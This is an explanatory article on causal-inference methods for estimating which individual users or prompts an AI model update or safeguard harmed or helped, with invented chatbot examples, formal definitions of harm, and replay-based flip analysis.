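# Estimating which individual cases an AI deployment, training change or safeguard harmed or helped

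## Why the effect on a single case cannot be observed

When a company releases an AI system, retrains it or adds a safeguard, the change may harm some people who would otherwise have been fine and protect others who would otherwise have been harmed. Many will fare the same either way. Estimating how many people fall into each group, and who they are, is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions. Statisticians faced the same problem in crop trials a century ago, and medical researchers face it whenever they test a drug. It is difficult because each person lives either with the change or without it, so nobody can observe how that person would have fared in the other case.

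In an invented example, a chatbot provider has 10,000 users who have told the chatbot they are in distress. Under the present safeguard, the chatbot continues the conversation and offers general support. The provider is considering having it refer these users to a crisis line much sooner. Without the change, 3% of them suffer a serious harm within 90 days, and with it, 2% do, so the change is an improvement on average. But an early referral might save one user, while another might take it as a rebuff and get worse, and we cannot tell from the two percentages how many users there are of each kind.

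### Potential outcomes and effect classes

Each user in the example is a *case*, the unit for which we want to know the effect. In other settings, a case could be a prompt, a conversation or an incident. Every case has two *potential outcomes*: the result it would have with the change and the result without it. The effect of the change on a user is the difference between the two. Once the provider has acted, only one of them happens, and nobody observes the other, which is called the *counterfactual outcome*.

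The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates this with Zeus, who dies after a heart transplant but would have lived without it. Readers know the transplant killed him only because the textbook gives both outcomes. A real surgeon would see only that the patient died after the operation, and would have to guess whether he would have lived without it.

If the outcome is simply harm or no harm, there are four possible pairs of potential outcomes, and so four *effect classes*:

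- **Harm caused:** the user comes to harm with the change and would not have without it.
- **Harm prevented:** the user would have come to harm without the change and does not with it.
- **Harmed either way:** the user comes to harm in both versions.
- **Unharmed either way:** the user comes to no harm in either.

Every user belongs to exactly one class. Epidemiologists have their own names for these classes. The course slides *L7 Confounding I* call people who come to harm in both versions "doomed" and people who come to harm in neither "immune". They call the "harm caused" class "causative" and the "harm prevented" class "preventive".

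The figures that a provider can measure are sums of these classes. The *harm rate* with the change, p1, is the share of people in the "harm caused" and "harmed either way" classes. The harm rate without it, p0, is the share in the "harm prevented" and "harmed either way" classes. The *average effect* is p1 minus p0. The "harmed either way" class appears in both rates and cancels out, which leaves the share caused minus the share prevented. In the example, that is 2% minus 3%, or minus one percentage point, which means 100 fewer people harmed among the 10,000.

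The idea of potential outcomes began in agriculture. In 1923 the statistician Jerzy Neyman imagined a field in which every plot had an "unknown potential yield" for each crop variety, although only one variety could grow there. His paper was published in English much later, as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. The version used in psychology and economics owes more to Rubin (1974), *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, which also applied the idea outside experiments. Holland (1986), *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the obstacle its current name, the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". No one can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so no one can observe the effect on that unit.

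In *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (2009), Greenland and Robins complain that Holland credited Rubin with a model that Neyman had formalised half a century earlier. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), Rubin credits Neyman with the model for randomised experiments and himself with extending it to observational studies, in which researchers do not control who receives which treatment.

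### Two tables that fit the same results

Suppose for a moment that someone could see both potential outcomes of all 10,000 users. Here is one thing they might find.

**Table A**

| | Unharmed with the change | Harmed with the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unharmed without the change** | 9,700 (unharmed either way) | 0 (harm caused) | 9,700 |
| **Harmed without the change** | 100 (harm prevented) | 200 (harmed either way) | 300 |
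| **Total** | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

And here is another.

**Table B**

| | Unharmed with the change | Harmed with the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unharmed without the change** | 9,500 (unharmed either way) | 200 (harm caused) | 9,700 |
| **Harmed without the change** | 300 (harm prevented) | 0 (harmed either way) | 300 |
| **Total** | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

In Table A the change spares 100 people and hurts nobody, while in Table B it spares 300 people and seriously harms 200 others who would have been fine without it. Most people would want to know which of these they were approving. But the harm rates are the same in both cases, because they depend only on the totals along the edges of the tables, which are identical.

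Suppose the provider now runs a randomized trial, giving the change to 5,000 users and leaving the other 5,000 as they were. Each half should contain about half of every effect class. If Table A is true, about 100 users with the change are harmed, all from the "harmed either way" class. About 150 users without it are harmed, 100 from the "harmed either way" class and 50 from the "harm prevented" class. If Table B is true, about 100 users with the change are harmed, all from the "harm caused" class, and about 150 without it are harmed, all from the "harm prevented" class. Under either table, the provider sees about 100 harms among users with the change and 150 among those without it.

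A bigger trial would not show which table is correct. With ten million users, the provider would know the 2% and 3% harm rates more precisely, but both tables would still fit. There are four unknown counts, and the three known facts (the total number of users and the two harm rates) are not enough to determine them all. Moving one person in Table A from "harmed either way" to "harm caused", and another from "unharmed either way" to "harm prevented", leaves both harm rates unchanged. Doing this 200 times turns Table A into Table B, and every table along the way fits the trial equally well.

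Statisticians say that the split is not *identified*. A quantity is identified if unlimited data, combined with the assumptions made, would determine its exact value. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, explains the problem using A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. If half the users click under each version, the new version may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of all users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. Kallus proves that the fraction of people a change makes worse off is identified only in degenerate cases, where the outcome under one of the two versions is the same for everyone who shares the same recorded characteristics. In the chatbot example, this would happen if nobody came to harm with the change, which real safeguards rarely achieve. The "harm caused" and "harmed either way" classes would then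 both be empty, and the provider could conclude that the change had prevented harm to exactly 300 people.

### What drawing lots provides

Randomisation still removes the link between a person's prospects and the version the person gets. If the provider had instead switched the change on only for the users its staff judged to be in most danger, that group might well have shown the higher harm rate even if the change protected many of its members, because they were in more danger to begin with. As Holland points out, the average outcome among those who received a treatment need not equal the average that would result if everyone received it. Randomised groups can still be uneven by chance, which Greenland and Robins count as a form of confounding (the mixing of a treatment's effect with differences that were there beforehand), but this problem shrinks as the number of users grows.

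When the groups are comparable, the half of users with the change can represent everyone with it, and the other half can represent everyone without it. Subtracting one harm rate from the other gives the average effect without pairing each user's two outcomes, because the difference between two averages equals the average of the individual differences.

Counting the effect classes does require the pairing. To fill in the inner cells of the tables, the provider would have to know which of the people harmed with the change would also have been harmed without it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a trial gives the distribution of outcomes under each condition but not which outcomes belong to the same unit. Similarly, a teacher with two piles of anonymous exam papers, one from spring and one from autumn, can work out how far the class average has moved but not how many pupils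 got worse.

Neyman had already encountered this problem in 1923. His formula for the uncertainty of a comparison between two crop varieties included the correlation between their yields on the same plot, but he had no direct way to estimate it because a plot can grow only one variety at a time. He advised setting the correlation to 1, its maximum, and accepting that the resulting margin of error might be too wide. That was reasonable for comparing averages, but it doesn't help estimate how many plots did worse with the new variety.

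An average effect of zero can therefore hide harm to some people and benefit to others. *Causal Inference* invents a population of 20 people, Zeus's extended family, in which 10 would die with a transplant and 10 would die without one, so the average effect is zero. The book lists both outcomes for each person, so we can see that the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live, save six who would otherwise die, and make no difference to the other eight. The example illustrates Kallus's argument that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'".

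### The average, the split and the single person

People who ask whether a change did harm may be asking about the average effect, the size of each effect class, or one particular person. People often treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, sort causal questions by the information each requires, partly to prevent this confusion. If we knew both potential outcomes for every person, we could count the people in each class, and we could work out the harm rates from the class sizes, but neither inference works in reverse.

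The average effect depends only on the two harm rates, and a randomised trial identifies it. Wu and Wang acknowledge that the average effect is enough for some decisions.

The size of each class depends on how the two outcomes are paired within each person, and a trial alone generally cannot determine it exactly but can narrow it to a range. The "harm caused" share has several names. Kallus calls it the "fraction negatively affected", and Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, call it the "proportion harmed by treatment". Wu and Wang call it the "treatment harm rate", which is easy to confuse with the ordinary harm rate p1. The two can differ. In Table A, for example, p1 is 2%, but the change harmed no one.

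Working out which class a named person belongs to is even harder. A user who received the change and then came to serious harm was neither spared nor unharmed, so either the change harmed her or she would have come to harm anyway. The change made no difference to her if Table A is true, but it caused her harm if Table B is true. Nothing in her record or in the trial favours one table over the other.

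Even knowing the class sizes would not settle every case. Suppose the provider learned that Table B was correct, then looked at a user who received the change and stayed well. That user is either one of the 300 whom the change spared from harm or one of the 9,500 who would not have been harmed either way, and the table does not show which. The average effect does not settle the case either. Holland warns that when effects vary widely between units, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit, however carefully it is estimated. When harm either happens or doesn't, an average reduction of one percentage point cannot be any individual's effect, because the change either prevents harm to that person, causes it or makes no difference.

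One objection to the four classes is that they treat each user's two outcomes as settled from the start, when luck surely plays some part in whether a person in distress comes to harm. Greenland and Robins report that critics have vigorously attacked this feature of the model, but none with evidence that the model had misled anyone in a real example. They add that the feature is optional, since one can give each person two probabilities of harm instead of two fixed outcomes. The harm rates and the average effect mean the same thing either way, but a user with a 3% risk without the change and a 2% risk with it might belong to no class in advance.

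### Why a prompt can be run twice

Holland thought the fundamental problem was more serious in some cases than in others. In one of his examples, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic course, and nobody can find out how that child would have scored after a year on the standard one. In another, a person can learn what a light switch does by looking at the lamp with the switch off, then turning it on and looking again.

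The switch is different because two assumptions are plausible for it. The first, which Holland calls *temporal stability*, is that the lamp responds the same way whenever someone tries the switch. The second, which he calls *causal transience*, is that trying the switch once doesn't change how the lamp responds the next time. If both hold, trying one condition after the other is as informative as seeing both at once.

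A prompt to a language model is much more like the switch than the child. A developer who keeps the old version of the model can send the same saved prompt to both the old and new versions and compare the answers. Neither run affects the other, as long as both start from the same stored conversation. Models usually choose their words partly at random, which makes a single comparison less informative. Holland noticed a similar problem with the switch, since one flick proves little if the light has been going on and off by itself all evening. But a developer can repeat the runs as often as necessary, and so can observe both potential outcomes for a model's outputs.

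The effect on the person who typed the prompt cannot be observed, because a user cannot live through the same 90 days twice. Switching the safeguard change off for one quarter and on for the next would not solve this, because events in the first quarter, especially a crisis, would affect the second. The provider could look for a near-identical user who got the other version and treat the two as interchangeable, an assumption that Holland calls *unit homogeneity*. Laboratory scientists constantly rely on this assumption and make it plausible by preparing their samples very carefully. But even they cannot prove it, and no one prepares people that way. Two users of the same age, with the same history and almost the same messages, may still differ in whatever determines how they respond to a referral.

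A rerun can show that the new model offered a crisis line where the old one would have kept talking, but not whether the user called it or how the next three months would have gone without the offer. The user lived through those months only once, after the offer had been made.

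## Defining the case, the change, the harm and the comparison

The provider cannot see both outcomes for any user, but it can decide which two outcomes to compare. The chatbot example has so far assumed that a case is a user, a harm is something "serious", the follow-up period is 90 days, and the comparison is with the present safeguard. Changing any of these choices would have moved some users into another effect class. A provider that waits for the results before choosing may, even unintentionally, choose the definitions that make its change look best. It should therefore write its choices down before anyone analyses the data.

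### Units, outcomes, cut-offs and windows

Imagine a different update to the same chatbot, whose 10,000 users send a million prompts a month between them. The old model gives 1,000 harmful replies, all to the same 100 users, who get ten each. The new model gives 600, each to a different user. The harm rate falls from 0.1% to 0.06% if a case is a prompt, but rises from 1% to 6% if a case is a person and the harm is receiving at least one harmful reply. Which rate matters depends on how the replies hurt people. If one harmful reply is enough to hurt someone, the update made things worse. If the damage builds up through repetition, the 100 users who got harmful replies from the old model may have been much worse off than anyone is now.

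A conversation is often a better unit than a prompt for a safeguard like the early referral, which acts once and changes what the user writes afterwards. But a user who starts three conversations in a week then counts as three cases, and the first conversation may affect the third.

Companies often start from incidents instead, because those are the cases they hear about. But incident reports leave out everyone the change protected, since those people have nothing to report.

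The outcome can be a harmful output, a harmful act or an injury. Suppose a chatbot explains to 500 people how to bypass the safety cut-out on a space heater, 20 of them try it, and two have a fire. An update then stops all 500 replies, but the 20 find the same instructions on a video site and the same two have a fire. The update has prevented 500 harms if the outcome is the output, but none if it is the fire. Developers may be tempted to use outputs as a proxy for acts and injuries, because outputs are the easiest of the three to count and the only ones a developer can rerun.

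Injuries vary in severity, so someone has to choose a cut-off for what counts as harm. A user who would have died under the present safeguard but spends a week in hospital under the new one is in the "harm prevented" class if the cut-off is death. If the cut-off is hospital admission, she is in the "harmed either way" class, and the count no longer shows that the change saved her life.

The time window has a similar effect. If an early referral delays a user's crisis from day 60 to day 120, it has prevented a harm within 90 days but not within a year. The provider also needs to start the window at an event that occurs under both versions, such as the user's first message about being in distress. If the window started at the referral, users who never got one would have no starting point. The rule for who counts as a case should also depend only on what happened before the change could have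 any effect. If the new version makes people more willing to say they are in distress, and the provider counts everyone who says so, it will be comparing two different groups of people.

"Refer users sooner" could mean adding a phone number to an otherwise unchanged reply or ending the conversation. A user might welcome the phone number but feel rejected if the conversation ended. Unless the provider specifies the wording, the model version and the setting that triggers the referral, "the outcome with the change" could mean any of several outcomes.

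### Choosing a baseline

The other half of the comparison is the *baseline*, which is what would have happened instead. In another invented case, a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a newly updated chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. It tells her she can. She takes it for a week and has a stomach bleed, which taking the two drugs together makes more likely. Suppose we knew what she would have done in each of five other situations.

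| Baseline | What would have happened | Effect class |
|---|---|---|
| No AI or other advice | She takes the ibuprofen she has at home and has the bleed | Harmed either way |
| The previous version | It gives the same wrong answer and she has the bleed | Harmed either way |
| A competitor's model | It warns her and she takes paracetamol instead | Harm caused |
| A web search | She skims past the warning and has the bleed | Harmed either way |
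| A pharmacist | The pharmacist asks what else she takes and stops her | Harm caused |

The woman, the answer and the bleed are the same in every row, so her effect class is undefined until someone names a baseline. The right baseline depends on the decision being made. A provider deciding whether to ship the update should compare it with the previous version, while a health service considering replacing its pharmacists' advice line with the chatbot should compare the chatbot with the pharmacists. For AI used in search, *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) recommends comparing it with existing web search.

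Some harms have no obvious baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates, case studies and expert judgement to estimate the risk in each scenario without large language models, then estimates how much risk the models add. It notes that the method works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these have no AI-free version to use as a baseline.

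Comparing each release only with the previous version can hide a gradual rise in harm. If each of ten successive releases raises the harm rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the rate rises by one point in total, but no single comparison shows more than a tenth. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this objection to judging new models only against existing ones, and warns that the total risk could grow exponentially. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies as it could a model it hosts itself. A provider can detect the drift by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the situation before its first release.

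### Substitution and marginal risk

When a model refuses a request, the user may take it elsewhere, which is called *substitution*. Suppose a new filter refuses 100 people a month who want help writing scam messages. Of these, 70 get the message from another company's model, 10 copy one from the web, and 20 give up. The filter has stopped 100 harmful outputs but at most 20 scams. Substitution can also make a refusal harmful. A user in distress who finds an early referral cold might move to a chatbot with no safeguards and end up worse off than if the provider's chatbot had kept talking to them.

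Arguments about releasing AI models often depend on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond that from what people could already do without it. A policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) suggests measuring it relative to closed models or to older technologies, and the estimate can be very different depending on which is used.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. The assessor specifies the threat, estimates the risk that would exist without open models, identifies the defences that would exist without them, presents evidence of the risk a release adds, judges how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper applies these steps to two kinds of misuse and finds that the marginal risk is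 low for one but considerable and hard to defend against for the other. The framework does not settle whether to release a model, because it includes no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces what is already cheap and easy to get, and finds that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with such alternatives. Even a careful comparison of capabilities is not enough to show that a model's marginal risk is low, because that claim is a prediction that people who would do harm with the model would otherwise have found something just as useful. Testing a rival model can show that it answers the same questions, but not that a scammer would have heard of it, paid for it or bothered to try it. The prediction can also go out of date. If the rival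 adds its own filter next month, some of the 70 scammers who switched to it will have nowhere to go, and the first company's filter will start to prevent more scams even though nobody has changed it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a "no AI" baseline. It compares a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI with one in which all the attackers in a scenario use it fully. The difference estimates what AI as a whole adds. Attributing that amount to one company's release would be wrong, because attackers who lost access to that model would still have the others.

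If two companies' models would each have written the same scam message, withdrawing only one changes nothing, because the scammer can substitute the other. Each company can then truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though the victim lost her savings to a message that one of the two models wrote.

### Two definitions of harm

Philosophers have long argued about cases like this, in which a second cause would have produced the same outcome if the first had not. Two groups of researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm that treat such cases differently.

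Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the idea that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. "Without it" is vague, so they compare the action with a specific *default action*, which the analyst has to choose. The harm done by action *a*, in circumstances *x* and with outcome *y*, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

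where ā is the default action, U is a number for how well off the person is, and the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default might have produced. For each of these, we ask how probable it is, given everything that actually happened, and how much better off the person would have been. If she would have been no better off, that outcome counts as zero, so possible gains never cancel out possible losses.

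The formula is simpler when each person ends up either well or badly off. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, write the expected harm as the average of max{0, Y₀ − Y₁}, where Y₀ is 1 if the person would be well under the baseline decision and 0 otherwise, and Y₁ is the same for the decision under consideration. Only someone who would be well under the baseline and badly off under the other decision adds to the average, so the expected harm is the share of people in the "harm caused" class. For the early referral, with the present safeguard as the default action, it is zero in Table A and 2% in Table B. Richens and colleagues define benefit symmetrically and prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average well-being between the two actions, which in the yes-or-no case is the average effect.

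Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because anyone who dies after taking it would have died without it. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the people it kills would have recovered without treatment.

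Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being that serves as the benchmark. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They also define *strict harm*, which adds the condition that the alternative would not have led to something even worse. The default utility distinguishes harming people from failing to benefit them. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are a normal part of a waiter's income, but not a waiter in a country without that custom.

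"Caused" here refers to what philosophers and computer scientists call *actual causation*, in which we imagine a different action but may keep some other facts as they really were, even if the different action would have changed them.

The two definitions give different results for the scam. Model A wrote the message, and if it had refused, the scammer would have got the message from model B. With refusal as the default action, the definition by Richens and colleagues puts the harm at zero, because model B would have written the message and the victim would still have lost her savings. Under the rival definition, we can hold fixed the fact that model B wrote nothing. If model A then refuses, no message goes out and she keeps her savings. Model A's reply therefore caused her loss, and if the default utility is that of a person who still has her savings, it harmed her. Beckers and colleagues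 give the example of Batman, who drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, and think it absurd to conclude that the heart attack did him no harm. Richens and colleagues agree that such cases involve harm, but they reach that result by leaving out the effect that runs through the second cause.

Each side has a counterexample to the other. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river watched by two enemy snipers. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sniper kills the soldier. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Yet under the definition based on actual causation, the officer harmed him, because a rescue would have worked if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired.

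In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. They compare all the options at once and use the utility of being cured as the default. By their count, Treatment 2 harms all 20% of the patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because four in five of the 20% who die after it would have survived with Treatment 2, assuming that the two treatments' effects are independent. Richens and colleagues reply that people usually measure a medicine's harms against a placebo rather than against the best possible choice for each patient. To judge whether a doctor did harm by withholding a treatment that the guidelines required, they would make that treatment the default.

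Neither definition gives an answer until someone has specified the alternatives, so the disagreement about defaults matters less than it first appears. Beckers and colleagues show this with a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only other option was to carry straight on into a worse crash, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says the car could have alerted him and that he would then have steered clear. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Similarly, under the definition by Richens and colleagues, the car harmed Bob if the default is to alert him, but not if the default is to carry straight on.

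The disagreement about causation matters more, and the better definition depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how many people would be spared if it held the model back. The scam victim would not be spared, but a count based on actual causation would include her. Such a count also breaks the link between harm, benefit and the average effect. The effect classes therefore follow the definition by Richens and colleagues. For deciding whether model A played a part in her loss, actual causation seems closer to what most people mean. The first definition can also count her loss, but only if the action under study includes both models, since she would have kept her savings if both had refused. A regulator who can bind both companies could make both models refuse, which a single company cannot do alone.

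### When one user's version affects another user

All of this assumes that each user has one outcome with the change and one without it. The assumption fails when a user's outcome depends on whether other people received the change, which statisticians call *interference*. Suppose Ana and Ben are friends who both use the chatbot. If Ben gets the early referral, he sends the crisis line's number to Ana.

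| | Ben without the change | Ben with the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana without the change** | Ana is harmed | Ana is unharmed |
| **Ana with the change** | Ana is unharmed | Ana is unharmed |

Without the change, Ana is harmed if Ben doesn't have it either and unharmed if he does, so she has no single "outcome without the change". She is therefore in the "harm prevented" class if Ben doesn't have the change and in the "unharmed either way" class if he does. With 10,000 users who might all affect one another, each user has a potential outcome for every possible way of handing out the change, so each has 2^10,000 potential outcomes instead of two.

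AI products create many such links, which can distort a trial in either direction. A user posts a new model's wrong medical advice on a forum, and people who still have the old model read it and follow it. Their injuries count against the old model, so the new one looks safer than it is. When a hospital gives half of its nurses an AI tool for spotting dangerous drug combinations, the other half learn from their colleagues which combinations to look out for. Mistakes fall in both groups, so the tool appears to have done little. An attacker whose account has a new filter can get a working method from someone whose account doesn't, which makes the filter look useless, although it might stop them both if every account had it. The trial could also overstate the filter's value, if attackers who run into it find a way round it and pass that on.

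One remedy is to make the case bigger. If Ana and Ben count as a single case, what they send each other stays within that case. A hospital ward or a school can be treated the same way. This works less well for forums and attackers, whose links have no clear boundary. The other remedy is to specify what everyone else receives. If we compare a world in which all users have the change with one in which none do, each user again has one definite outcome in each world. But a trial that gives the change to half of the users creates neither world, so its results apply to those worlds only if interference is small.

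### A specification for the safeguard example

For the early referral, the provider could write the following. Each case is one of the 10,000 adults who tell the chatbot during the study period that they are in distress. Each adult is counted once, from the first message in which they say so. The change is to answer that message with a fixed reply that gives the crisis line's number, after which the conversation continues as usual with the same model. The baseline is the safeguard in place on the day the study began. The harm is a death or an overnight hospital stay resulting from a mental health crisis within 90 days of the first message, even if the user has stopped using the chatbot. Under both the change and the baseline, users can still turn to other chatbots, websites, friends or doctors, and the effects of doing so count as part of the outcome. The comparison is between all 10,000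 users receiving the change and none of them receiving it. The provider will look for signs that users are passing the number on to one another.

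## Running the same prompts through the old and new model

The provider can rerun saved prompts on the old and new models, which is known as *replay*, but it cannot rerun the outcome it specified, a death or a night in hospital. In replay, each case is a prompt rather than a person, and the harm is an output, such as a reply that encourages self-harm or a refusal that leaves a distressed user without help.

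Outside researchers often can't do this because companies withdraw their old models. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested how often three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would try to persuade people on harmful topics. On topics such as committing physical violence, the latest version tried about 50 percentage points less often. But Google changed the available version twice while the researchers were designing the test, so they had to compare the versions on an older set of topics, for which they already had the earlier versions' answers.

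If the old model handled a prompt correctly and the new one gets it wrong, engineers call it a *negative flip*. The reverse is a *positive flip*. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) also includes the prompts that both models get right and those that both get wrong, which gives the same four effect classes as before, but for outputs. It calculates the negative flip rate as a share of all prompts. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calculates it as a share of the prompts that the old model got right, which can give a much higher rate. When Sheng and Lu replaced Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, 365 answers went from right to wrong, which is 12% of all the questions but 29% of those that Qwen 2.5 had got right.

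### Why one run of each model is not enough

Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can appear to flip even if nothing about the model has changed. The remedy is to run every prompt several times on each version:

1. Fix the prompts and the *grader*, the person or program that labels each output as harmful or not, before running anything.
2. Run each prompt K times on each version, with the settings that users get.
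3. Divide the number of harmful outputs by K to estimate the prompt's probability of harm under each version.
4. Test whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain.
5. Make the test stricter to allow for the number of prompts.
6. Report the shares of prompts that improved, worsened or remain undetermined.

Suppose one prompt gets a harmful output in 3 of 10 runs on the old model and 8 of 10 on the new one. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, calculates how likely a split at least this lopsided would be if the version made no difference. Chance alone would then decide how the 11 harmful outputs fell among the 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways for them to fall, and 11,720 of these are at least as lopsided as 3 and 8, in either direction. Dividing 11,720 by 167,960 gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05 for statistical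 significance. With 20 runs on each model and 6 and 16 harmful outputs, the proportions would be the same, but the p-value would be about 0.004.

Testing many prompts creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If an update changes nothing and the developer tests 2,000 prompts, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will label about 100 of them as improved or worsened. Fisher's test gives fewer false alarms than that when K is small, because only a few different counts are possible. The usual correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false labels among the prompts that the developer flags. Suppose the limit is 10% and 200 prompts have p-values below 0.01. Chance could account for about 20 of them (2,000 × 0.01), which is 10% of the 200, so the developer can keep all 200 labels. If only 50 prompts have p-values that low, 20 would be 40% of them, and the developer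 has to use a stricter cut-off.

The remaining prompts are undetermined, and the update may still have changed them. If an update raises a prompt's probability of harm from 1% to 3%, ten runs on each model will produce no harmful outputs about two times in three. A good chance of detecting the rise requires roughly 800 runs on each model, and more after correcting for the number of prompts tested. But if users send a million prompts like this, the update adds about 20,000 harmful outputs. The developer should therefore also report the average change across all the prompts, which it can estimate well even when it can say little about any one of them.

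The labels describe a prompt's probability of harm. Whether a particular harmful run would have been harmless on the other model is a separate question, because the answer depends on how we pair the two models' random draws.

### How much retraining alone changes

The method for training changes comes from *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), which examines whether larger models do worse than smaller ones on any individual questions. The study used five sizes of BERT, a language model that predates today's chatbots. Its main results come from a test in which the model judges how the meanings of two sentences are related.

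They first compared a model of the largest size with one of the next size down. The large model was right on 7% of the questions where the smaller one was wrong, and wrong on 4.5% of those where the smaller one was right. The extra size may not have caused all of those new errors, because training also involves random choices, which are determined by a number called the *seed*. Two copies of the smaller model that differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, disagreed on about 8% of the questions, although their overall accuracy differed by just 0.1 percentage points. Changing the seed for pretraining, the long first stage, changed about another 2% of the answers.

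Zhong and colleagues therefore pretrained ten models of each size from different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, for a total of 50 models per size. They calculated how often models of each size got each question right. These averages were still noisy, so to estimate on how many questions accuracy would seem to fall by chance, they split the pretrained models into two mixed groups, each with five small and five large models. The two groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them on a question must be noise.

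Zhong and colleagues found that accuracy fell by at least 40 percentage points on 4.22% of the questions between the smallest and largest models, but on only 0.35% between the mixed groups. The difference, 3.87%, is a lower bound on the share of questions that really got worse. On any question where the large models are no worse, a fall this large occurs at least as often between the mixed groups as in the real comparison, so only questions that really got worse can account for the excess. Zhong and colleagues tried every possible size of fall and kept the one that gave the highest bound. They estimate that this choice exaggerates the bound by at most a tenth.

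So the largest models did worse on at least about 4% of the questions, although their average accuracy was 10 points higher. An earlier version of the calculation gave 6%, but it treated all 50 models of each size as independent, even though each set of five shared the same pretraining. The 4% figure comes from combining each set of five into one.

With ten pretrained models of each size, Fisher's test and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gave a bound of only 1.9%. With two of each, they gave zero, while the mixed-group method still gave 1.9%. With few runs, even the most extreme result for a single question can't produce a p-value small enough to remain significant after the correction. The mixed-group method avoids this by analyzing all the questions together, but it only estimates how many got worse, so a developer who wants to know which ones still has to test them one by one.

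Zhong and colleagues measured the average effect of a change in training recipe, in their case training a larger model instead of a smaller one. A provider about to release an update usually wants to know how its finished new model compares with the old one, because that is the model it will ship. A harmful reply caused by an unlucky seed is still harmful, so the comparison should include the seed's influence. For this comparison, the provider needs only to run each model repeatedly. But it can't then conclude that its new safety data caused the worse replies, since retraining on the old data with another seed might have made just as many replies worse. To find out, it would have to train several models on each dataset. That was affordable for BERT and may be for a short round of fine-tuning, but few companies would pretrain a leading model ten times to answer the question.

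### Repeated runs of two finished models

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared finished models. He ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics ten times each on four small models, which were older and newer versions of Meta's Llama (3 and 3.1) and of Qwen (2.5 and 3). To decide which questions' scores had changed, he used the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved after therapy. The index divides the change in a question's score by the typical measurement error in such a change. A change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

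Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but Cacioli found reliable changes on 21% of the questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen. Almost as many of these changes were for the worse as for the better. Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and Qwen 3 did worse in law, though each improved in the other three subjects.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look because Cacioli used one error figure for every question in a model pair, 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the standard error of the difference between two sets of ten runs is √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10), or about 0.22. The pooled figures are much lower because they include the many questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, which have almost no noise. With either figure, a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But a question that both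 models get right exactly half the time would show a change of two or more about half the time by chance. Cacioli acknowledges that the single figure is a simplification but calls it conservative, because more changes counted as reliable when he let the error vary with difficulty. For questions near 50%, however, the single figure is too small.

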